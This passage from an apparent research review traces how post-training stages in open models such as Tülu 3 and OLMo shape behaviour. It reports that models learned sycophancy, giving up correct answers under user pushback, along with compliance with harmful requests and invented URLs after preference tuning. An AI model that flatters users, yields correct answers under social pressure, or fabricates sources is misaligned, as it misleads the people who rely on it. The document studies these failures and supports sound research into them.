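Li and colleagues suggest that the higher effective rank after SFT and DPO may encourage exploration, though they call their findings primarily correlational. In the games, however, DPO made Tülu 3 more predictable at both sizes, which is a reason to doubt that suggestion. Both results can be true, because effective rank describes how representations vary across many texts, while the games depend on how a model spreads its probability after a single prompt. A rise in effective rank alone therefore does not show that a model's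 answers have become more varied.

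## OLMo: published data, branches and checkpoints within stages

Ai2 could publish only part of Tülu 3's training data because Meta had trained the base model. Ai2 trains its OLMo models from scratch and publishes their pretraining and midtraining data too, along with checkpoints saved partway through training. Olmo 3, the 2025 generation, has several branches with different post-training on the same base. Researchers can use these releases to follow a behaviour through a single stage, trace it to particular training examples, and retrain from an earlier checkpoint to test their explanation.

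### What Ai2 released

OLMo 2 comes in four sizes: 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B. Like Tülu 3, it starts as a base model and is trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that guess whether a text was in a model's training data, lists a separate set of preference pairs for each size. It also infers from Ai2's documentation that the 1B model had an extra round of RLVR on mathematics. A difference between two sizes may therefore come from the data as well as the size.

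Olmo 3 comes in 7B and 32B sizes. Ettinger and colleagues released the final model from each stage and all the intermediate checkpoints. They also published the base models' training text and the larger pools they drew it from.

| Stage or branch | Data | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix | 5.9 trillion tokens | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | 100 billion tokens | Two runs of 100 billion tokens, merged |
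| Long documents | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Finished base model | | Olmo-3-1025-7B | Olmo-3-1125-32B |
| Think (SFT, DPO, RLVR) | Dolci-Think | Olmo-3-7B-Think | Olmo-3-32B-Think, Olmo-3.1-32B-Think |
| Instruct (SFT, DPO, RLVR) | Dolci-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct |
| RL-Zero (RLVR only) | Dolci-RL-Zero | Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero, in Math, Code, IF, General and Mix versions | None |

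The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. Ai2 made the 3.1 version of the 32B Think model by continuing the original's reinforcement learning for another 21 days. The two releases are therefore an earlier and a later checkpoint from the same stage.

Several branches help researchers narrow down causes. If the Instruct model flatters users and the Think model doesn't, their shared pretraining alone can't explain the flattery. Llama 3.1 allows part of this comparison, since Tülu 3 and Meta's own Instruct model share a base, but Meta hasn't published its intermediate stages.

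### Stronger responses against weaker ones

OLMo 2's preference pairs, like most of Tülu 3's, came from GPT-4o's ratings of responses from a pool of models. Olmo 3's pairs use delta learning, which contrasts a stronger model's response with a weaker model's. The model being trained learns from the difference, so the preferred response needn't be better than what that model could already write. Ettinger and colleagues report that these pairs improved the Think model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone could achieve. For the Instruct model, they added multi-turn conversations and adjusted response lengths to encourage shorter answers.

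This matters for studies of approval-seeking because, when the label depends only on which model wrote the response, DPO rewards anything the stronger model does more often than the weaker one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stronger model flatters the user in 30% of its replies and the weaker one in 10%, independently of each other. In 27% of pairs, only the preferred reply would flatter, and in 7%, only the rejected reply would. When just one reply in a pair flatters, it would therefore be the preferred one about four times out of five, even though no rater had approved of the flattery.

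A rise in flattery across Olmo 3's DPO stage would therefore be weak evidence that optimising for approval causes flattery. The stronger model may have learned to flatter from its own preference tuning, so raters could still be an indirect cause. OLMo 2's preference pairs suit this question better, although GPT-4o rated them.

### Reinforcement learning straight from the base

Ai2 trained the RL-Zero models with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT examples or preference pairs, so neither can explain a difference between the base and an RL-Zero model. If the Think model becomes more confident in wrong answers during RLVR, it may be amplifying a habit from its SFT examples. But if an RL-Zero model changes in the same way, those examples aren't necessary for the effect.

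Ai2 trained separate RL-Zero models on mathematics, code, precise instruction-following and a general mix, so researchers can check whether an effect depends on the kind of task.

Ettinger and colleagues removed RL-Zero prompts that overlapped with the pretraining or midtraining data. They wanted to avoid a problem with earlier experiments of this kind, which used base models with undisclosed training data. If a base model has already seen the test questions, even rewards unrelated to correctness can raise its score as much as rewards for correct answers.

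### What the base model has already seen

RL-Zero skips the SFT stage, but its base model has already trained on instructions and worked reasoning. These totals come from adding up the sources in Olmo 3's midtraining mix:

| Type of text | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.4 |
| Code | 20.0 |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2 |
| Questions and answers | 13.9 |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3 |
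| Instructions with responses | 6.1 |
| Scientific PDFs | 5.0 |

Reasoning traces and instructions make up about 14% of the mix. Of the instruction tokens, 1.1 billion come from Tülu 3's SFT data, including examples the Tülu team had left out of its final set. The other 5 billion come from Flan, a collection of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. Olmo 3's base model was therefore trained on many of the conversations that Ai2 used to turn Llama 3.1 into a chat model. Other language models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, generated many of the reasoning traces.

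The model was trained on more of this material in the long-document stage, where about two thirds of the tokens came from the midtraining mix. For the 7B model, that is 33 billion tokens, which would include roughly another 4.8 billion tokens of reasoning and instructions if the proportions stayed the same. Some of the long documents also contained exercises generated by OLMo 2's 32B Instruct model.

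Ettinger and colleagues tested the effect of the reasoning and instruction data by training on 100 billion tokens of an earlier version of the mix, with and without that data. Including it raised the average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7. Scores rose in all six groups of tests, most in mathematics (43.1 to 48.7). They didn't measure flattery or invented sources.

When the training conversations included the special tokens that mark chat turns, the model printed those tokens in its answers. Its score on GSM8K fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. With ordinary text in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.02. The final mix uses no chat template and separates messages with blank lines. A researcher who tests the base and SFT checkpoints with the same chat template therefore gives the base model unfamiliar markup.

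The 7B model's average mathematics score rose from 23.5 after pretraining to 59.8 after midtraining, then fell to 54.4 after training on long documents. Researchers can use the end-of-pretraining checkpoint as an additional baseline from before preference training, which Tülu 3 and Zephyr don't offer. Huang and Cai needed checkpoints from within base training to find that yielding to users rose during midtraining.

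### Following a behaviour within a stage

Ravulapalli and Chadha studied how well models recall pairings given in a prompt. Each prompt lists several names with a task for each, followed by distracting text and a question about one name's task. They ran this test on the four published stages of OLMo 2 7B. Out of 400 trials, the base model failed 194, the SFT model 58, the DPO model 49 and the final model 48. Nearly all the improvement came during SFT, but with only one checkpoint before SFT and one after, they couldn't tell whether it was sudden or gradual.

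For reinforcement learning, they tested five checkpoints from within the stage, all from the RL-Zero model trained on code. Over 2,400 training steps, the share of correct answers when the prompt contained ten pairings fell from 0.590 to 0.510. The reward depended on code and didn't directly test memory for these pairings, so the fall would be a side effect of the training.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct answer from the model's internal activations. The probe's accuracy showed no clear trend while the model's accuracy fell. One possible explanation is that the activations still contained the information but the model used it less well.

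There are reasons to be cautious about this explanation. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that finding no significant trend doesn't prove the information was unchanged. In another analysis of training on code rewards, they retrained the probe at each checkpoint, and its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.792. The accuracy of a probe trained only on the base model fell further, to 0.714. Some of the information may therefore have been lost or become harder to read.

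The fall in the model's own accuracy is also uncertain. Each checkpoint had 300 trials, so if the trials were independent, the drop of 8 percentage points would be about two standard errors, which is borderline. The result comes from a single training run. Still, intermediate checkpoints let researchers check whether a change builds up over the stage or appears only in the last checkpoint, which a four-stage series can't show.

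### Tracing a behaviour to preference pairs

Comparing checkpoints from before and after preference tuning can suggest that the tuning caused a behaviour. With the preference data, researchers can look for the responsible examples, remove them and retrain the model. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) did this with OLMo 2 7B.

The study began with a behaviour that differed between the SFT and DPO checkpoints. Both models refused plain harmful requests, but when a request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, the DPO model often complied while the SFT model usually still refused. One prompt asked for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor. None of the SFT model's 100 responses were harmful, compared with 95% of the DPO model's. The increase was larger in the 32B model.

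To find the cause, Goodfire looked for preference pairs that resembled this change. Let $a(x,y)$ be the SFT model's average activation at one layer while it reads response $y$ to prompt $x$. Goodfire generated 8,000 harmful prompts and kept the 150 that showed the behaviour most cleanly. For these, it averaged the difference between the two models' responses:

$$b=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150}\Big[a(x_j,y_j^{\mathrm{DPO}})-a(x_j,y_j^{\mathrm{SFT}})\Big]$$

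The result, $b$, is a direction in the model's activations that represents the change from refusing to complying. Each preference pair has a direction too, from the rejected response to the preferred one:

$$d_i=a(x_i,y_{w,i})-a(x_i,y_{l,i})$$

Goodfire ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of $b$ and $d_i$, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the highest-ranked pairs, which scored just under 0.6, the prompt was harmful or explicit, the preferred response complied, and the rejected response refused.

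Goodfire then repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint with altered data. It compared the resulting model's harmful responses to 120 real user prompts with those of a model retrained on the original data.

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four selected models | 84% |

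This is much stronger evidence than a stage contrast, because Goodfire changed the data while keeping the starting checkpoint the same, and also tried removing pairs at random. The results show that about 8% of the preference pairs were responsible for much of the behaviour. The 84% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because Goodfire used four ranking methods to choose which models to drop, got four different sets, and reported the one that worked best. Removing or swapping the 30,000 pairs also made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests, and swapping them slightly lowered its mathematics score.

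GPT-4o's ratings had produced conflicting preference pairs. In some, the preferred response mocked a public figure's appearance, while in others it refused a harmless request, such as one for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. Pairs like these may also help explain why Tülu 3 refused fewer jailbreaks after DPO, though Goodfire didn't test that.

### When removing examples doesn't work

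Tracing other behaviours to training data has been less successful. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a similar experiment on SFT data. The researchers started from the midtrained Olmo 3 7B checkpoint and ran a low-compute version of SFT on 25,000 examples, training a small set of added weights. They chose several behaviours that SFT had changed, removed the examples that seemed most responsible for each, and trained again. This worked little better than removing examples at random, except for refusals.

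Goodfire's success also involved refusals, which are easy to recognise in a single response, so the examples that teach them may be easy to find. A tone or habit spread faintly across thousands of examples would be harder to remove.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict what a preference dataset would teach before training on it. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret, such as religious language or the style of a refusal. They looked for features that were more common in the preferred responses of Olmo 3's dataset than in the rejected ones. These differences accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much groups of features changed during DPO. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, accounting for 58%.

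Most of Bhalla and colleagues' training runs, including those behind the prediction figures, started from Llama 3.1 8B and used Olmo 3's data, although Ai2 (2026) describes the study as work on Olmo. They repeated the safety experiments on Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and a 70B Llama model. In all of these experiments, DPO made the model comply with more harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones.

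The method also found changes that few people would think to test for. According to Ai2, preference training made the model more willing to write fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond. More worryingly, when prompts asked for resources on sensitive topics, DPO increased the number of links in the answers, and Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that almost all of those URLs were invented. The increase in links resembles the increase in citations across Tülu 3's DPO stage, and here the researchers could identify the preference pairs that encouraged it.

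To reduce unwanted effects without removing data, Bhalla and colleagues modified the DPO loss. One version adds a score for the unwanted trait:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(g_\theta(x,y_w)-g_\theta(x,y_l)\big)+\lambda\big(A(x,y_w)-A(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $A$ measures how strongly a response shows the trait, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. If the preferred response shows more of the trait, the added term already accounts for some of the preference, so the model has less to learn from that pair. For example, if the added term equals 2, the loss on the pair at the start of training is 0.13 instead of 0.69, and its gradient is about a quarter as large.

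Only a related method, which subtracts a trait score from the reward, fairly consistently restored refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. The best correction reduced the average effect for the four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, but the reduction was statistically significant only for invented links, and not for the other three, which included flattering replies to physics speculation. The Llama model already scored high on general sycophancy tests after SFT on Olmo 3's data, and DPO changed its scores only slightly.

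Other researchers are using the open data to study different traits. *Where do LLM values come from* tracks Olmo's values through post-training. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes an attempt to trace social reasoning to individual training documents. The team used influence functions, which estimate how much a document affected a model's answer to a question.

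### Restarting from a released checkpoint

Goodfire's experiment restarted training with one thing changed. A researcher could also keep Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint and prompts but have people choose the preferred responses. Comparing that model with one trained on AI choices between the same responses would help separate the effects of human and AI judgement. In the sycophancy dispute, researchers have already retrained from that checkpoint to look for the cause.

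Restarting late in training is relatively cheap. Ettinger and colleagues report that the first 32B Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Base training took about 47 of those days. A sweep over DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each job. At the same price, one job would cost at most about $2,300, and a job for a 7B model should cost less. Changing something early in pretraining would mean paying for most of the training again.

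Researchers who restart training from a checkpoint should first retrain on the unmodified data, as Goodfire did, and compare the altered run with that one. Their software and settings may differ from Ai2's, and a direct comparison with Ai2's released model would mix those differences with the effect of changing the data.

### What remains limited

The largest OLMo model has 32 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for the largest Tülu 3 model, so a behaviour that appears only in larger models could be missing from the whole OLMo family. Ai2 made Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 and reused data and techniques between them, so if all three flatter users more after SFT, that is weaker evidence of a general pattern than the same result from three unrelated developers.

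For most stages, Ai2 released the result of one chosen run. The 32B base models are a partial exception, because Ettinger and colleagues report scores for separate midtraining runs. Two runs of Olmo 3 32B with different random seeds scored 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics. Ai2 then averaged their weights, and the merged model scored 69.7. Training never passed through the merged model, which makes it harder to follow a behaviour continuously across that stage. There is no similar set of repeated runs to show how much flattery or fabrication varies by chance in post-training.

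Olmicro, released in November 2026, has 1,707 intermediate base checkpoints, which show base training in much finer detail. Researchers could use them to find when a behaviour first appears in a base model. To study preference tuning, they would also need SFT and preference-tuned models trained from one of those checkpoints.

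## Sycophancy: three studies of the same checkpoints that disagree

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that raters reward agreement, so preference tuning teaches a model to agree. Much of the evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in five AI assistants trained with human feedback. In existing human comparisons, raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, and both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic response to a correct one. The paper concluded only that human judgements are probably part of the cause.

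*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined people's choices in three datasets. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. People's apparent preference for flattery may therefore partly be a preference for responses that agree with users who are right.

Comparisons like these show what preference tuning might reward, but not how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from that stage. In 2026, three groups used released checkpoints to find out. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, August 2026) traced a sharp rise in sycophancy to DPO. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, October 2026) reported two kinds of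 sycophancy, one from pretraining and one from post-training. Yang and colleagues (November 2026) concluded that preference tuning is probably not the main cause. All three groups tested Tülu 3 8B, and two of them tested OLMo 3 7B, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

### Scores after every stage

Yang and colleagues compared OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3, a 3B model from Hugging Face. SmolLM3 has public checkpoints for its base model, a midtraining stage on reasoning, SFT, and preference tuning with anchored preference optimization (APO), a relative of DPO. Its final model is a weighted average of the APO checkpoint and a version specialised for long documents. This averaging involves no training, so a change at that step is not evidence about the effect of any training objective. SmolLM3's preference prompts also came from Tülu 3's 8B set, so the two series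 are not fully independent.

They used three benchmarks:

- SycEval has questions on mathematics and medicine. When a checkpoint answers correctly, it receives rebuttals that argue for a particular wrong answer, some with an invented citation. The score is the share of rebuttals that lead to a wrong answer.
- The opinion test, which comes from Anthropic, has a user describe their background and views, then ask which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of answers that side with the user, so 50% is neutral.
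- ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in replies to people who want advice. The score averages four rates, such as how often the model validates the user's feelings or avoids telling them what to do.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference-tuned | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
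| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the preference-tuned checkpoint's score. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. Three of those four rows are for OLMo 3, whose score rose on every benchmark.

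The evidence against preference tuning as the main cause of sycophancy is strongest for social sycophancy, most of which was present before DPO. On open-ended requests for advice, OLMo 3's base model validated the user in 26.4% of its replies, close to the 19.3% for people. The SFT checkpoint did so in 83.9% and the DPO checkpoint in 89.5%. Many of the base model's replies were incoherent, but the rate among the coherent ones was still only 47.1%.

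### Ratios and increments

The 92% figure doesn't isolate the effect of SFT, because the ratio uses the model's whole score, including what it scored before SFT and the scale's neutral starting point. On opinions, OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint scored 79.6, which is 97% of the DPO checkpoint's 81.8. But the base model had already scored 71.6, or 88%, and a model that sided with users at random would score 50, or 61%.

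The increments on the opinion test give a different picture:

| | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | +8.0 | +2.2 | +11.7 | +21.9 |
| Tülu 3 | +12.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 | +21.4 |

SFT produced 59% of the rise in sycophancy in Tülu 3 and 37% in OLMo 3. DPO produced about a third of Tülu 3's rise overall and nearly all of it on the philosophy questions, where agreement went from 75.9% in the base model to 77.2% after SFT and 90.4% after DPO.

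OLMo 3's largest increase came during RLVR, after the stage that the dispute is about. RLVR included chat prompts with no checkable answer, so some responses must have been scored by something other than an answer key, and optimisation for a judge's approval could have contributed to the 11.7-point increase. Yang and colleagues didn't separate the effects of the different prompts. A first test would be to compare the RL-Zero models that Ai2 trained only on mathematics with those it trained on general prompts.

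Increments are also hard to interpret on SycEval, where SFT lowered the score in all three models. The base models' high scores are more likely to come from the prompt than from a tendency to defer to people learned in pretraining. After the rebuttal, Yang and colleagues gave base models the words "Revised Answer:" to continue from. In ordinary text, an answer under that label usually differs from the one before it, so a good text predictor should change its answer whether or not it tends to defer to people. The lower scores after SFT therefore may not mean that SFT made the models less likely to give up correct answers.

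The ELEPHANT average also depends on which rates it includes, and it uses only four of the seven in the full results. One omitted rate measures how often a model avoids giving direct guidance to people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. DPO raised that rate by 18.1 points in OLMo 3 and 15.7 in Tülu 3. Another omitted rate, for accepting those people's framing of events, fell by 17.2 points in OLMo 3. With all seven included, Tülu 3's change at DPO goes from −0.8 to +1.5, and preference tuning raises the average in five of nine cases. These differences are small, as are many of those behind the original count.

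### How far a claim moves an answer

A model can keep its answer because it gives the user's claim little weight, or because it was very sure to begin with. Yao and colleagues separate these using multiple-choice questions, where they can read the probability of every option directly. They ask each question once on its own and once after a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". Let $\hat a$ be the model's own answer, $x$ the suggested one, $p_0$ the probabilities without the suggestion and $p(\cdot\mid s)$ the probabilities with suggestion $s$. Then

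$$\text{gap}_0=\log p_0(\hat a)-\log p_0(x),\qquad \text{gap}(s)=\log p(\hat a\mid s)-\log p(x\mid s),$$

$$\text{push}=\text{gap}_0-\text{gap}(s).$$

The gap is how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. A flip happens when the suggested option becomes the model's top answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

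Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct answer is C and the user suggests B:

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of C and of B, no suggestion | 0.60 and 0.15 | 0.96 and 0.01 |
| Original gap | 1.39 | 4.56 |
| Push | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Gap after the suggestion | −0.69 | 2.48 |
| Odds of C against B after the suggestion | 1 to 2 | 12 to 1 |
| Flip | Yes | No |

The user's suggestion divides the odds of C against B by eight in both models, so both give it the same weight. But only the base model changes its answer, so the post-trained model would look more resistant on a test that counts changed answers.

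Post-training made the real models much firmer. It multiplied the top answer's median lead over the second-ranked answer by a factor of two to twenty, while accuracy mostly changed by a few points. A fall in the flip rate after post-training can therefore come from firmness alone.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints, comprising four base models (OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) and models trained from them, including both Meta's Instruct model and Tülu 3 for Llama. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim shifted its answers more than a claim from a stranger described as almost always wrong. The study made ten such comparisons on each of four datasets. In 196 of the 200 cases across the five released models, the stronger suggestion was the same as in the base model. Part of this deference is simple priming, since the sentence "One of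 the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B.

The results differed when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models dropped more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. When the user instead named a wrong answer, post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence had flipped only 12% to 52% of answers when it came before the question.

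Yao and colleagues conclude that giving way in conversation comes from post-training and is already present after SFT. Their evidence is good for post-training as a whole but thinner for SFT. Only OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 had public SFT checkpoints, and OLMo 2's base model had to be left out of this test because it stopped answering with a letter. The only remaining comparison between a base model and its SFT checkpoint is therefore Llama 3.1 with Tülu 3 SFT. After SFT, giving way under a plain objection fell with DPO in Tülu 3 but kept increasing through every stage in OLMo 2.

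### A trait carried by neutral data

Blank and colleagues studied only the second kind of sycophancy. They used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, that all 49 models in their study answered correctly. After the model gave the correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." None of the objections suggested a different answer. OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time, the DPO checkpoint 31.6% and the final model 33.0%.

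They then trained new models from the SFT checkpoint to find out which part of the DPO stage was responsible. Excluding 10,000 conversations, half of OLMo 3's preference pairs use delta learning, with Qwen3-32B writing every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B writing every rejected one. For the other half, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models.

| Further training from the OLMo 3 SFT checkpoint | Gives way (%) |
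|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| DPO on the delta-learning pairs only | 38.1 |
| DPO on the same pairs, preferred and rejected swapped | 0.6 |
| DPO on the GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1 |
| SFT on the preferred responses | 21.3 |
| Six other preference losses | 32.4 to 44.5 |

Imitating the preferred responses gave less than half the increase the released model showed after DPO. All six alternative losses, which, like DPO, learn from bad responses as well as good ones, matched or exceeded DPO's increase. (The highest figure is unreliable because almost half of that model's second answers were unreadable.) The increase therefore depends on the contrast between good and bad responses rather than on DPO's particular formula.

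The pairs contain almost nothing that looks sycophantic. Only 4% are multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of those. A language model classified 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with a stance the user had taken. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time. On the face of it, these pairs should have taught the model to resist false claims.

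Blank and colleagues explain the rise by the difference between the two teachers. If model $C$ writes every preferred response and model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is

$$r(y)=\ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)},$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to response $y$. Training on this reward makes the student more like $C$ and less like $R$, apparently even in situations that the pairs never cover. Qwen3-32B gave way 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%, a ratio of more than 20. The student ended at 38.1%, far above either teacher, as one might expect if it had learned the direction of the difference and not the behaviour of the preferred model.

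Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between their rates predicted the student's rate fairly well ($R^2=0.76$). But more sycophantic teachers are often more capable too, and the results don't fully separate the effects of sycophancy and capability. OLMo 2 7B gave way more than OLMo 2 32B, and preferring the 7B model's responses made the student more sycophantic than preferring the 32B model's (17.9% against 11.9%), which supports sycophancy as the explanation. The Qwen3 models don't fit this explanation. The 4B model gave way slightly more than the 14B model (6.7% against 5.3%), but the student's rate was only 6.6% when the 4B model's responses were preferred, compared with 24.5% when the 14B model's were. Something about the stronger model's answers, perhaps their quality or style, seems to matter as well.

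Blank and colleagues looked for suspicious examples with the method Goodfire had used to trace harmful compliance to particular pairs, but sycophancy stayed high even after they removed 60,000 pairs. Training on 75,000 random delta-learning pairs reproduced almost the whole rise in sycophancy.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) later reproduced the main findings in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Under 1% of the pairs looked sycophantic, and more of the sycophancy was in the rejected responses. Keeping the data unchanged, they estimated a direction in the SFT model's activations that corresponds to sycophancy, and added a training penalty whenever the model's preference for one response over the other depended on that direction. The resulting model kept nearly all the benchmark gains from DPO while its sycophancy stayed close to the SFT level,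 so those gains don't require the rise in sycophancy. Filtering the data gave a much worse trade-off between benchmark gains and sycophancy, similar to training with a lower learning rate.

### What reconciles the results

Comparing the effect of DPO alone across the tests removes much of the apparent conflict:

| Change from SFT to DPO (points) | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way, no alternative named (Blank and colleagues) | +19.1 | −4.4 |
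| Gives way, wrong answer named (Blank and colleagues) | −0.8 | −10.2 |
| SycEval, wrong answer named (Yang and colleagues) | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Sides with the user's opinion (Yang and colleagues) | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| ELEPHANT (Yang and colleagues) | +4.0 | −0.8 |

In all three studies, DPO made Tülu 3 give way less often on factual questions. The studies disagree mostly about OLMo 3, and much of that disagreement comes from how the objection is worded. Every SycEval rebuttal includes a specific wrong answer. When Blank and colleagues included one too, OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint already gave way 97.5% of the time, which left DPO almost no room to raise the rate. Anyone using only those prompts would conclude that DPO had no effect. When Blank and colleagues left the wrong answer out, the SFT and DPO checkpoints differed by 19 points.

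SycEval also mixes the two behaviours that Yao and colleagues traced to different stages. Half of its rebuttals come after the model has answered, and the rest come before the question in a fresh prompt, where base models already defer. A single score for both can't clearly show a change in one of them.

The studies also calculate their rates on different questions. Yang and colleagues use the questions each checkpoint answered correctly, so the set changes between stages. In OLMo 3, the SycEval score rose by 6.6 points on mathematics and fell by 4.5 points on medicine at the DPO stage, so the overall rise of 3.3 points depends on how many correct answers came from each subject. Blank and colleagues keep the questions fixed, which makes stages easier to compare, but they use only the 7% of exam questions that every model answered correctly. Models are probably more confident in their answers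 to these easy questions, so the rates are likely to be lower than on harder ones.

Blank and colleagues tested whether differences in preference data explain the opposite results for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. They kept Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and prompts but replaced the responses with new ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. After DPO, the model gave way 27.0% of the time, compared with 7.0% for the released DPO checkpoint. So the effect of preference tuning on this behaviour can reverse depending on the source of the pairs. Delta learning isn't the only cause, though, because the GPT-judged pairs also raised sycophancy in OLMo 3.

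### What remains in conflict

The studies still disagree about how to find the source of sycophancy in training data. Yang and colleagues computed a sycophancy direction from 450 opinion questions by comparing a model's activations on answers that agreed with the user and answers that didn't. They then measured how strongly each stage's training examples activated it. SFT and preference examples scored about equally in SmolLM3, while preference examples scored higher in OLMo 3 and lower in Tülu 3. Counting repeated passes through the data, SFT used 43 times as many examples as preference tuning for SmolLM3, 17 times as many for OLMo 3 and 7 times as many for Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues therefore infer that exposure to sycophancy is probably greatest during SFT.

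These counts of examples are weak evidence about effects because they don't measure what DPO learns from, which is the difference between two responses. In all three series, the preferred responses scored higher on the direction than the rejected ones. A small stage can also change a model a lot. Tülu 3's DPO stage had a seventh of the exposure and still raised the 8B model's MATH score by 10.5 points.

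The direction may also be measuring something other than sycophancy. One of the highest-scoring examples is a problem about what Mr. Johnson will spend taking three children to the pool, and Yang and colleagues note that such data tends to contain named people and cheerful words. At the layer they used for scoring, adding the direction to OLMo 3's activations raised judged sycophancy by only 0.8 points out of 100, well within the margin of error. If Blank and colleagues are right, searching for sycophantic examples can also miss the cause altogether, because data that looks neutral more than doubled the behaviour.

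Blank and colleagues also overstate their case when they write that sycophantic agreement "emerges" in DPO. The SFT checkpoint already gave way on one question in eight, and they didn't test the base model. They measured how much DPO added, but not what share of the total came from earlier stages. Huang and Cai found that yielding rose sharply during OLMo 3's midtraining, which is a reason to expect that share to be substantial.

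### Whose preferences, and at which stage

The original claim was about human raters, and the preference stages of these three series provide little evidence about them, because the labels came mostly from AI judges or from which model had written a response. Even a firm finding that these stages don't increase sycophancy would not show that human preferences don't, and the rise that Blank and colleagues found in OLMo 3 can't be attributed to human raters.

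Human preferences may instead have entered earlier, through SFT. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger, preference-tuned models wrote much of the SFT data. If GPT-4o learned to validate users because raters liked it, a model trained to imitate GPT-4o would learn to do the same during SFT. Comparing checkpoints from each stage would then correctly place the rise at SFT, even though the original cause was preference tuning in another company's model.

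Yang and colleagues found that the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains human-written Reddit replies, activated the sycophancy direction less than the SFT or preference data of any of the three series. This would be expected if model-written text were the source, but Reddit replies differ from chatbot answers in many other ways. Blank and colleagues' SFT run is more direct evidence. Imitating responses from other post-trained models, with no rejected responses to learn from, raised the rate of giving way from 12.5% to 21.3%. To test inheritance properly, researchers could fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same prompts, one using answers written by people and the other using answers from a preference-tuned model, and compare them before any preference tuning.

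## Closed models and open-weight models without a published base

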